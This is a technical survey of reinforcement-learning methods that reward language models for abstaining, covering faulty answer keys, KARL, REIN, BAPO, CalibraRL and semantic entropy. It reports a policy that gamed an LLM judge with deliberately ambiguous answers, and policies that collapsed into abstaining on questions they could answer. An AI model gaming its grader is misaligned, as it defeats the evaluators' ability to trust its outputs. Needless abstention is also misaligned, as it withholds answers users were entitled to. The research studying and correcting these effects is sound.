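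The penalty also discourages the model from admitting ignorance. On a solvable problem that the policy has no chance of solving, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1. Such a policy does better by abstaining only if it is at least 77% sure that the problem is unanswerable, or 50% sure if it can also name the flaw. Abstain-R1 teaches a model to say that a question cannot be answered, and why, but not to say that it can't answer a question that others could.

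### Errors in the answer key

Even carefully built datasets contain many errors. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of FrontierMath's problems were faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the revised version, released in June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest set, it corrected 12 of 50 and removed 7.

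Some of these errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in the program that graded one Tier 4 problem. After Epoch fixed it, five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 received credit for solutions they had already submitted. Another Tier 4 problem had a faulty statement, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it after Epoch corrected the wording.

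Experts' solutions can be wrong too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. The answers are numbers that a model can't easily guess. With access to the web, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found a subtle error in each of the original solutions, and the corrected solutions agreed with Astra's. They also found that two prompts didn't fully specify their conventions, so they widened the answer key to accept the different conventions the models had used.

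So when a strong model disagrees with the answer key, there is good reason to check the key, but the disagreement doesn't show which is right. Without web access, Astra wrongly rejected two solvable problems as impossible, but it solved both when it could search. The only problem that none of the five systems solved asks for a differential equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that its intended solution involves some play on the terms in the prompt, so the wording may partly explain the failures.

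The harm a wrong key does in training depends on the reward. Suppose six of eight rollouts give the correct answer, two abstain, and the key is wrong. Under a right-or-wrong reward, all eight rollouts fail, which wastes computation but does no harm. Under a ternary reward with λ = 1, the six correct answers score −1 and the group's mean is −0.75. Both abstentions then have a positive advantage, and the policy learns to withhold an answer it gets right three quarters of the time. A rule that labels the question unknown because no rollout matched the key makes the same mistake. If one rollout shares the key's error, even the right-or-wrong reward does harm, because it reinforces that rollout and discourages the correct ones.

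Labeling a policy ignorant of a problem when every attempt in a group fails becomes less accurate as the policy improves, unless someone repairs the faulty answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training problems have keys that no correct answer can match. If the policy fails every attempt at 400 of the sound problems, faulty keys account for 50 of 450 all-fail groups, or 11%. Once it fails every attempt at only 50 of the sound problems, faulty keys account for half of the all-fail groups.

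### Unsolved problems and unsolvable ones

The fact that today's models can't solve a problem is poor evidence that it has no solution. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on the revised set by September 2026. According to QbitAI, Astra also solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved.

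Repairs to the problems account for some of this rise, but not most of it. The revision left 31 of the original 50 problems unchanged. The best models of July 2025 could have solved only two or three of these, and Astra missed at most one. Someone who had labelled the tier's sound problems as unanswerable in July 2025, because every available model had repeatedly failed them, would have been wrong about all of them within 14 months.

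Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) shows how hard it is to tell from samples whether a model can solve a problem. Epoch ran GPT-5 on the easier tiers 32 times, picked ten problems the model had never solved, and ran it another 100 times on each. None of the 1,000 extra attempts succeeded. But as Epoch AI points out, if a problem has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it would solve the problem in only about one in 1,000 attempts. The model would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it.

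The same article estimated that about 20% of the problems in these tiers were out of reach for the models of the time, after allowing 10% for errors. No model had then solved 125 of the 290 private problems. The later revision corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, a far larger share than the 10% allowed for. Some of the faulty problems may have been among the solved ones, so we can't tell how many of the failures were due to errors. The failures alone couldn't have shown this at the time either.

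### Evidence that a problem has no answer

The strongest evidence that a problem has no answer is a proof of impossibility. Mathematicians spent decades trying to settle the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, until Gödel and Cohen showed that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute it. "This cannot be determined from these axioms" is therefore a theorem, which no number of failed attempts to settle the hypothesis could have established.

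Showing that a problem is ill-posed usually takes something much simpler, which anyone can check. For the blackboard problem, two valid answers are enough. The numbers from 1 to 69 without 7 have the required average, and so do the numbers from 27 to 44 without 37. If a problem's conditions contradict each other, a derivation of the contradiction is enough. Some experiments in Datalog, a simple logic language, use refutations that a program can check. In FrontierMath Erdős, a Lean disproof certifies that a conjecture is false as firmly as a proof certifies that it's true, but failing to find either one certifies nothing.

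Knowing that a premise was deleted is weaker evidence than a certificate, because the premise may not have mattered. If a problem gives all three angles of a triangle, deleting one changes nothing, since the other two determine it. The original answer still fits the edited problem, so a second case that satisfies the remaining conditions but gives a different answer is enough to show that the premise was needed. The edit also has to be hard to recognise by its style. If it removes all of a question's context, a policy can learn to abstain on short, abrupt prompts without considering what is missing.

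Repeated sampling can't replace any of this evidence, though it may help a trainer decide which answer keys to recheck. If every rollout gives the same answer and the checker rejects it, the key may be wrong, or the policy may be making a consistent mistake. Known edits and certificates cover only the problems that someone has edited or analysed. Most all-fail groups in ordinary training have neither, so the trainer still has to decide what reward an abstention in them should get.

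## Paying for abstention when the whole group fails

KARL (Gao et al., April 2026) and REIN (Huang et al., August 2026) both label the model as ignorant of a question when the whole group fails. They reward "I don't know" only in those groups.

### KARL's reward

KARL scores each rollout according to whether anything in its group is correct.

| Group | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
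|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct rollout | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No correct rollout | – | +1 | −1 |

Suppose three of eight rollouts abstain and five give wrong answers. KARL rewards each abstention with +1 and each wrong answer with −1, so the mean reward is −0.25. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each abstention has an advantage of +1.25 and each wrong answer −0.75. Once any rollout succeeds, KARL gives abstentions the same reward as wrong answers. If one of the five had been right, it would earn +1 and the other seven rollouts −1, for advantages of +1.75 and −0.25. In that group, a fixed ternary reward with λ = 1 would still favour abstention, with an advantage of +0.375.

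### Early collapse and the two stages

A policy that trains on this reward from the first step abstains too much, and the fixed ternary reward has the same problem. Gao and colleagues drew eight responses per question from two untrained models and looked at the groups that mixed abstentions with other responses, since only these can change how often a model abstains. Most of these groups contained only errors and abstentions. Abstention has a positive advantage in every such group, so the policy learns to abstain before it has learned to answer. With a batch size of 64, a policy under the fixed ternary reward soon abstained on every question. All the rewards in each group were then equal, so learning stopped.

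A smaller reward for abstaining doesn't prevent this. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in a group of four errors and four abstentions, the errors get an advantage of −1 and the abstentions +1, whether the reward for abstaining is 0.05 or 1. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a Wikipedia search tool, using rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With no reward for abstaining, the model answered 49% of test questions correctly. When the reward for abstaining was 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% of them, even though that reward should favour answering whenever the chance of success exceeds 5%.

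KARL therefore splits training into two stages. In the first half of the run, half of the questions use the ordinary right-or-wrong reward and the other half use KARL's own. Under the right-or-wrong reward, a group with only errors and abstentions produces no update, so on those questions the policy mainly learns to answer. On the other questions, KARL's reward keeps some abstentions in the rollouts. In the second half, every question uses KARL's reward.

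Both parts of the first-stage mixture are necessary. When Gao and colleagues used KARL's reward throughout training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 36.0% of NaturalQuestions correctly and abstained on 50.0%. When they used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. The final model never abstained and answered 44.5% of the questions wrongly.

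### Results on NaturalQuestions

Gao and colleagues trained a model on 19,200 questions, with eight rollouts per question. The model gave short answers without reasoning, and a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, compared them with the answer key.

| Model and method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
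| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, right-or-wrong reward | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed ternary reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

KARL clearly improves on prompting, with more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. Whether it improves on the fixed ternary reward depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With Llama, KARL gave 7.8 points more correct answers than the ternary reward and 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it does better if the penalty for an error is less than 1.5 times the reward for a correct answer. With Qwen, the increases were 14.4 and 19.1 points, which lowers that threshold to 0.75 times. The ternary reward weights the two equally, and by that measure KARL does better with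 Llama and worse with Qwen. Its advantage was larger on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that neither method had trained on. There, KARL with Llama gave 18.7 points more correct answers than the ternary reward and 5.5 points more wrong ones.

The second stage replaced some correct answers with abstentions, although Gao and colleagues describe it as turning persistent errors into abstentions while largely preserving accuracy. When they kept the first-stage mixture for the whole run, Llama answered 50.6% of the questions correctly and 31.4% wrongly. With the full method, it answered 42.7% correctly and 16.7% wrongly, so about a third of the additional abstentions replaced correct answers.

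The method also depends on the training questions. On a set that the untrained model answered correctly about 90% of the time, almost every group contained a correct answer, so the policy rarely received a reward for abstaining. After training, it abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. A set with a success rate of about 10% worked nearly as well as the standard one.

A policy can also exploit the way the checker recognises abstentions. When Gao and colleagues used a language model alone to judge whether each response was correct, wrong or an abstention, the policy learned to write ambiguous responses. The judge could count such a response as correct if it contained the right answer and as an expression of uncertainty if it didn't, so the policy avoided the penalty for errors. Gao and colleagues closed this loophole by first searching each response for phrases such as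 "I don't know" and sending only the remaining responses to the judge.

### REIN's version

REIN applies the same label to a policy that drafts an answer and assesses it before committing to it. The abstention reward is +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an abstention in a group with a correct answer, +1 for an abstention in an all-fail group, and 0 for a wrong answer. It has a weight of 4, and a separate accuracy reward has a weight of 8. If the accuracy reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the two together give 12 for a correct answer, 4 for an abstention in an all-fail group, −4 for any other abstention, and 0 for a wrong answer. Smaller rewards cover the format and whether the policy judged its draft correctly.

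Huang and colleagues trained on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. They first offered "I don't know" as an option in the prompt, then removed that cue later in training. Qwen2.5-7B trained using GRPO with only the accuracy and format rewards answered 84.6% of the GSM8K test problems correctly and 15.2% wrongly. Adding the abstention reward cut wrong answers to 9.2%, with 84.3% correct. The full method, which also rewards accurate self-assessment, reached 8.8% wrong and 85.0% correct. The abstention reward therefore accounted for nearly all of the drop in errors, with almost no loss of correct answers.

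A model trained with the fixed ternary reward answered 80.6% of GSM8K correctly and 12.1% wrongly, so REIN did better on both counts. The gain carried over to competition problems from MATH, but REIN still answered 32.6% of those wrongly, compared with 36.3% for the ternary reward. REIN abstained more on harder problems, from 3.2% at the easiest of the five MATH levels to 31.8% at the hardest, but across four test sets it failed to abstain on 27–34% of questions where none of 64 samples was correct. One of the paper's supplementary tables needs checking because the untrained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have identical scores in every column.

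Huang and colleagues also varied K, the number of rollouts in a group. With 4, 8 and 16 rollouts, the label was right for 78.4%, 84.2% and 89.7% of GSM8K problems, and for 72.1%, 79.5% and 85.3% of MATH problems. If "right" means agreement with their 64-sample test, some of this improvement is automatic, because a larger group resembles 64 samples more closely. The figures would then measure how well a small sample predicts a large one, not how well the label detects missing knowledge. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing the label as "an empirical, policy-relative boundary rather than an oracle label".

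### Abstention that confirms itself

A label defined relative to the policy also depends on how often the policy abstains. An abstention can't be correct, so a group with many abstentions contains fewer answers that could show the policy can answer the question. Gao and colleagues do not analyse this effect, but its size follows from KARL's reward table.

Suppose that each of the other G − 1 rollouts attempts an answer with probability a, and that an attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance that none of them is correct is

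Q = (1 − ap)^(G−1).

A rollout that abstains earns +1 with probability Q and −1 otherwise, which averages 2Q − 1. A rollout that answers earns +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, which averages 2p − 1. Abstaining therefore has the higher expected reward when

(1 − ap)^(G−1) > p.

The answer threshold is the value of p at which the two sides are equal. The second column of the table gives it for groups of eight.

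| Other rollouts that attempt an answer | Threshold on the raw reward | Threshold after subtracting the group mean |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| One in five | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Almost none | Close to 1 | Close to 0.50 |

When every other rollout abstains, Q equals 1, and abstaining has the higher expected reward for every p below 1. Even a policy that would be right 90% of the time scores higher on average by saying "I don't know", because the other abstentions count as evidence that it doesn't know the answer.

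GRPO weakens the effect, because it compares each reward with the group's mean. A single correct answer changes the reward of every abstention in its group from +1 to −1, which lowers the mean and raises the advantage of the correct answer. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage of an abstention is proportional to

a × [(1 − p)(1 − ap)^(G−2) − p].

Abstention becomes more likely when the part in square brackets is positive. The third column of the table shows the resulting thresholds, which rise to 0.5 at most. The bracket is multiplied by a, so the signal shrinks as attempts become rare. A policy that almost always abstains on a question it could answer correctly 90% of the time is pushed towards answering only in the rare groups where some rollout attempts an answer.

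For questions of moderate difficulty, the outcome can depend on how often the policy initially attempts them. If p = 0.3, for example, training with the mean subtracted favours answering when the policy attempts the question in more than about 44% of rollouts, and abstaining when it attempts it less often. Two equally able policies can therefore drift in opposite directions, and each will produce groups in which its behaviour appears justified.

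REIN's weights make this less severe. When all the other rollouts abstain, an abstention earns 4 and an attempt earns 12p on average, so answering has the higher expected raw reward whenever p is above one third.

### Group size as a hidden price for errors

Even if every other rollout attempts an answer, KARL's threshold depends on the group size. With a = 1, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering when (1 − p)^(G−1) > p, and subtracting the mean doesn't change this condition. The last column of the table shows the penalty λ that would give the same threshold under a fixed ternary reward.

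| Rollouts per group | Answer threshold | Equivalent penalty for an error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

KARL's table appears to penalize a wrong answer as much as it rewards a correct one. But in a group of eight, the policy has the same incentive as if the penalty for an error were about a quarter of the reward for a correct answer, and in a group of 16, about a seventh. By contrast, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) shows that under a fixed reward, the three reward values alone determine the threshold. A KARL user who doubles the group size to get a more reliable label will also teach the policy to guess more, probably without meaning to.

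A random guess on a four-option question has p = 0.25, which is below the threshold for groups of four and above the threshold for groups of eight. The same reward table therefore trains the policy to abstain with groups of four and to guess with groups of eight.

This is because a larger group is more likely to contain a lucky correct answer. After one such answer, "I don't know" is no longer the best response and earns the same −1 as an error, even if the policy would probably be wrong on its next attempt.

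The experiments only partly match the calculation. When Gao and colleagues increased the group from four to eight, abstention fell from 56.8% to 40.6% and errors rose from 12.0% to 16.7%, as the calculation predicts. But a further increase to 16 changed little, with 42.2% abstentions and 16.0% errors. In REIN, larger groups led to slightly more abstention, with the share of GSM8K problems that the policy attempted falling from 95.8% with four rollouts to 93.8% with 16. One possible reason is that when a policy seldom abstains, a larger group is more likely to contain an abstention for the reward to reinforce. The calculation also gives only the incentive in one group on one question, while a policy trains on thousands of groups and many other factors affect what it learns.

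### Letting the policy explore first

Before abstention is rewarded on every question, KARL's first stage raises both p and the number of attempts, which reduces the risk of early collapse. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar solution for search agents, with a reward that adds 0.5 for "I don't know" when no rollout in the group is correct. In a first version, the policy learned to abstain on hard questions instead of working on them, which limited its accuracy.

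They then switched the bonus off during early training, except when abstentions fell below 5% of responses, and switched it on once validation accuracy had stopped improving. After switching it on, they resampled all-fail groups up to twice to look for a correct answer or an abstention. They also withheld the bonus if a group of eight contained at least four different answers, which they took as a sign that the policy was still exploring. With these measures, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 44.8% of questions correctly and abstained on 16.8%. Without the delay and the diversity check, it answered 37.8% correctly and abstained on 35.2%.

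A delay changes the policy's starting point, but not the reward eventually used to train it. The length of the delay is also another setting that affects how cautious the policy becomes. As Gao and colleagues lengthened KARL's first stage from nothing to the whole run, correct answers rose from 36.0% to 50.6% and errors from 14.0% to 31.4%. They chose to end the first stage halfway through the run because that gave the best value on their reliability score, so the choice depended on how much weight the score implicitly gives to errors.

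### Labels from rollouts that have to answer

A more direct repair is to sample separate rollouts in which the policy is told to answer, and to use them only for the label. This sets a to 1, so abstentions no longer mask what the policy can answer. Che and colleagues used such rollouts to monitor a policy that had collapsed. On 500 questions it could answer well, the median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1 to 0.008 or less within ten optimiser steps, yet 94–97% of its forced answers remained correct. At a probability of 0.008, about 94% of groups of eight would contain only abstentions, and KARL would label the question unknown each time.

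BAPO also reports that a model trained without the abstention bonus could answer about a quarter of the questions on which the finished model abstained, in at least one of five attempts. Some of those successes may be luck, but the result suggests that some abstentions were unnecessary.

Eight extra rollouts per question roughly double the compute needed for sampling. The group-size problem also remains if a single success still decides the label. And a model told to answer may guess where it would otherwise have abstained, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it knew.

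### Labels from an earlier model

Freezing the source of the label also stops the policy from influencing it. Zhang and colleagues do this in AWA-RL, the method they built after their search agent collapsed at a reward of 0.05. They first measure how often a model trained without abstention answers each question correctly. If that success rate is s, a later abstention on the question earns

1 − s^γ,

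where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the courage factor, and s counts as at least 0.05. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the current policy succeeds as often as the earlier model did, answering pays when p is above 0.5 for γ = 1, and above about 0.25 for γ = 0.2. The program also lowers the reward when a whole batch contains more abstentions than the old success rates imply, and raises it when there are fewer.

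Starting from a model that had already practised searching, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 answered 52.9% of questions correctly and abstained on 19.2%. Without a reward for abstention, training produced a model that answered 55.2% correctly and abstained on 1.2%. The reward raised the share of attempted answers that were right from 55.9% to 66.2%. Comparing policies with similar abstention rates is more informative. With γ = 0.25, AWA-RL abstained on 22.5% of questions and answered 50.9% correctly. With a fixed reward of 0.2, the policy abstained on 23.9% and answered 48.8% correctly, so adapting the reward to each question helped slightly.

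Like other labels made before training, these can go out of date. Suppose the earlier model solved a question 10% of the time and the policy now solves it 50% of the time. With γ = 1, abstaining still earns 0.9 and answering earns 0.5. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.37, so answering is better. A graded reward can therefore tolerate some error in the label if the designer sets it low enough, unlike a fixed known-or-unknown mark. Zhang and colleagues also removed the questions that the model always solved or always failed in a trial run. Their training set therefore lacks the hardest cases, because the questions that the model always failed are the ones KARL would label unknown.

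### Requiring more than one success

The last remedy keeps the policy's own rollouts but replaces "any success" with the success rate among the attempts. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed ternary reward with λ = 1. After GRPO calculates the advantages, it adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the success rate as uncertain. It starts with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, updates on the group's correct and wrong answers, and calculates the probability q that the true rate is below 0.5. An abstention then earns 0.5 × (2q − 1).

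The table compares the methods on a group with two abstentions and six attempts.

| Attempts | Abstention reward in KARL | Added to abstention's advantage in TIAR | Abstention reward in CalibraRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 correct, 6 wrong | +1 | +1 | +0.49 |
| 1 correct, 5 wrong | −1 | +0.67 | +0.44 |
| 3 correct, 3 wrong | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 correct, 1 wrong | −1 | −0.67 | −0.44 |

One lucky answer barely changes the last two columns. Neither method counts an abstention as a failure, so a policy can't make a question look harder by declining to answer it. CalibraRL also accounts for small samples, so if seven rollouts abstain and the eighth is wrong, it adds only 0.25, while TIAR adds the full +1.

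Pan and colleagues adjust the advantage rather than the reward, because a higher reward for abstention also raises the group's mean. On a hard question, that reduces the advantage of the few correct answers. When they changed the reward directly, average accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with the fixed ternary reward. Adjusting the advantage brought little measurable benefit. It gave a better abstention score than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, about what chance would produce, and each result comes from a single training run.

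The evidence for CalibraRL is somewhat stronger. Zhang and colleagues first resampled questions on which a Llama model had abstained. When the model did answer, it was usually wrong on many of these questions, but right more than half the time on some and almost always right on a few. They then trained models to answer from retrieved Wikipedia passages. On NaturalQuestions, their figures imply that Llama-3-8B answered 26.5% correctly and 12.1% wrongly with CalibraRL, compared with 33.7% and 19.4% with the fixed ternary reward. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives practically equal net scores. Across three datasets, Qwen2.5-7B's net score was 20.9 with CalibraRL and 15.4 with the ternary reward. But CalibraRL also penalises confident errors, and when Zhang and colleagues replaced its adaptive abstention reward with a constant zero, Qwen's net score fell only to 20.3.

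By default, both methods set the success rate that justifies an answer at 0.5, and both need some rollouts to attempt the question. If all eight rollouts in a group abstain, TIAR makes no adjustment and CalibraRL gives every rollout a reward of zero. A policy that has stopped attempting a question therefore gets no signal from it, even if it has since become able to answer.

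## Semantic entropy as a sign of ignorance

A label based on failed rollouts needs an answer key, which many questions don't have. Semantic entropy doesn't need one, because it measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. The idea is that a model will keep giving the same answer if it knows it, but will give different answers if it is guessing.

### How to calculate it

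The calculation starts with several sampled answers to the same question. A program sorts them into groups that share a meaning and computes

H = −Σ P(c) log P(c),

where P(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for the capital of Australia, and says Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. With natural logarithms, which give a result in nats, the entropy is

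H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

Ten identical answers would give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or 2.30. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the entropy would still be 0.90 if the model had said Sydney six times and Canberra three times.

Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" as a reply to "What is the capital of France?", but not on its own. Grouping matters because ordinary entropy counts every wording as a separate answer. If half the replies were "The capital of France is Paris" and half were "Paris is France's capital", the entropy over wordings would be 0.69 and the semantic entropy would be zero.

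*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) traces semantic entropy to a 2023 paper by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar and a 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar and others, who used it to detect hallucinations. Later work has trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations, which avoids repeated sampling.

Semantic entropy is estimated from a few samples, so it can be wrong by chance. A model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time will give it in all ten samples about 35% of the time, and the measured entropy will then be zero.

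### How well it predicts errors

By 2026, semantic entropy was a standard baseline for newer scores. Huang and colleagues tested several such scores on a fixed set of answers from their REIN model. The table gives the chance that each score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Score | Model runs per question | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
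| Likelihood of the answer, adjusted for length | 1 | 0.741 | 0.703 |
| Probability of "true" when asked about the answer | 2 | 0.779 | 0.724 |
| Semantic entropy | 16 | 0.836 | 0.781 |
| Agreement among samples | 16 | 0.849 | 0.792 |
| The model's written self-assessment | 1 | 0.857 | 0.786 |
| Self-assessment and agreement together | 17 | 0.884 | 0.818 |

Semantic entropy is clearly better than likelihood, but simple agreement is slightly better still and easier to calculate. Self-assessment did as well as either with a single run, though REIN had trained the model to assess its answers on GSM8K, so other models may be worse at assessing theirs.

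Even when semantic entropy ranks answers well, the ignorance labels based on it can be wrong. When the model withheld the 10% of GSM8K answers with the highest entropy, its accuracy on the rest rose from 88.1% to 91.6%, so about 57% of the withheld answers were correct. With a perfect ranking, all of them would have been wrong. On MATH, where the model made many more errors, about 24% of the withheld answers were correct. A cut-off that works on hard questions can therefore produce mostly false ignorance labels on easy ones.

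### Fine-tuning on entropy labels

Tjandra and colleagues were among the first to use semantic entropy for training as well as detection, though they used imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each training question ten times at a temperature of 1 and once at 0.1. If the semantic entropy of the ten answers exceeded a threshold, the researchers trained the model to reply "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, they trained it to repeat its low-temperature answer, even if it was wrong.

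They labeled the questions without an answer key but used one to choose the threshold. They trained a model at each of nine thresholds from 0.25 to 2.25 and kept the one that did best on 500 questions with known answers. Without such a test set, someone would have to guess how much disagreement should count as ignorance.

To compare the results, they used a distance from the ideal of answering everything correctly. For N questions with C correct answers and I wrong ones, it is

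√((I² + (N − C)²) / (2N²)).

A perfect model scores 0, a model that gets every answer wrong scores 1, and one that always abstains scores 0.71. The table gives averages over several factual datasets.

| Training labels | Full sentences, same dataset | Short answers, same dataset | Full sentences, new dataset | Short answers, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.380 | 0.467 | 0.425 | 0.525 |
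| Semantic entropy, grouped by Llama-3-70B | 0.364 | 0.428 | 0.406 | 0.473 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by DeBERTa | 0.411 | 0.427 | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.485 |
| Correctness of one answer (R-Tuning) | 0.399 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.508 |

Tjandra and colleagues report a reduction of up to 30% with semantic entropy relative to entropy over wordings, but the reduction relative to the original model on the same task is about 4%. The improvement was larger for short answers, at 8–10%.

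The model that groups the answers also matters. DeBERTa, a small language model trained to judge entailment, worked about as well as Llama-3-70B on short answers. On full sentences, training with DeBERTa's groups gave worse results than no training.

### Rewarding each answer by the size of its group

One entropy value per question gives every answer the same label, even though an answer that appears in six samples is more likely to be correct than one that appears once. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) labels each answer separately during GRPO training. The policy gives an answer and then writes "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as an abstention. In a group of ten rollouts, the confidence reward is 1 for "sure" if at least five rollouts share the answer, and 1 for "unsure" otherwise. In the Australian example, the six rollouts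 that answer Canberra would be rewarded for "sure" and the other four for "unsure".

The same rule would reward expressing confidence in Sydney if six rollouts agreed on it, so An and Xu add a reward for correct answers. This reward does need an answer key, and it has four times the weight of the confidence reward. The confidence reward still depends only on agreement, so a correct answer that only two rollouts share earns more when the policy marks it "unsure".

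Before training, they removed every question with an entropy below 1. The answers to such questions agree so much that training on them would mostly reinforce confidence, and the policy would then abstain too rarely. Similar answers also earn similar rewards, which gives GRPO little to learn from. The filter would have removed the Canberra question, at 0.90, but kept a question whose answers split 5–3–2, at 1.03. It also removes questions on which the model consistently repeats a false answer, where agreement is most misleading.

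They trained on factual questions from Pararel and gave each model a score from 0 to 100 that combined answering what the original model knew and abstaining on what it didn't. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, labelling each answer led to higher scores on new datasets than using a single entropy label per question, with 70.8 against 65.0 on TriviaQA, 61.3 against 49.5 on NaturalQuestions and 62.3 against 57.0 on SciQ. On Pararel, the two were almost equal at 74.3 and 73.9, and R-Tuning scored higher, at 79.0.

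The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the finer labels. The version with a single entropy label trained on data in which "I don't know" had replaced the reference answers to uncertain questions. The other version kept the reference answers and earned most of its reward by matching them. Its accuracy on Pararel rose from 48.8% to 59.4%, so some of its advantage may come from training on the reference answers.

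### What a spread of answers can mean

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ, but answers can agree or differ for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. The table gives some possible sets of ten answers.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| The same correct answer every time | 0 | 100% |
| The same false answer every time | 0 | 0% |
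| Five correct, five with the same false answer | 0.69 | 50% |
| Six correct, four with different false answers | 1.23 | 60% |
| Ten different answers, all acceptable | 2.30 | 100% |
| Ten different answers, all false | 2.30 | 0% |

The second row is the most serious problem. Gekhman and colleagues' Gemma model had a 76% chance of answering "BMW" when asked who makes the Volvo B58. At that rate, at least five of ten samples would say "BMW" about 98% of the time, and An and Xu's confidence reward would be higher for answering "sure". Huang and colleagues report a related result for majority voting. When Qwen2.5-7B gave its most common answer out of 16, its average accuracy rose by 6.8 percentage points, but the share of its wrong answers that it rated reliable also rose, from 40% to 42%. They explain that voting removes the errors the model is least sure of and leaves the ones it makes consistently.

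Entropy can also be high when the model is not ignorant. "Name a river in France" has many correct answers, so a model that can answer correctly may give a different one each time. "When did the war end?" has a different answer for each war the user might mean, and the right response is to ask which one. Answers can also differ only in precision. "Cape York in Queensland" entails "Queensland", but not the reverse, so a test that requires entailment in both directions puts them in separate groups.

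Semantic entropy also ignores how serious a disagreement is. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* that the measure depends only on the sizes of the groups, so it treats a small slip at the end of a sound solution like a completely wrong approach. They also argue that high entropy often marks ambiguous or partly solved problems, where some lines of reasoning earn a reward and others don't. GRPO can learn most from those problems, so rewarding abstention on them could stop the policy from practising where practice would help.

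BAPO withholds its abstention bonus from groups with many different answers, while Tjandra and colleagues treat the same variety as a reason to teach abstention. Either approach can be right, depending on the question, but semantic entropy alone isn't enough to determine which one applies.

Grouping answers by meaning is less reliable when responses are long or open-ended. A model may judge equivalence inconsistently, matching answer A with B and B with C but not A with C. An and Xu's program adds an answer to a group if it matches any member, so it would put all three together and give an entropy of zero. A program that compares new answers only with the group's first member would put C in its own group and give an entropy of 0.64. In mathematics, a program can avoid most of this problem by comparing only final answers, but essays and proofs have no short final answer to compare. Two good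 essays rarely entail each other in full, so a strict test would put nearly every essay in its own group.

### Making agreement the reward

In *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a model to reduce semantic entropy rather than only using it as a label. Their method, EMPO, uses no answer key and does not reward abstention itself. It is relevant here because it directly optimises semantic entropy, as any abstention reward based on that measure would also do to some degree.

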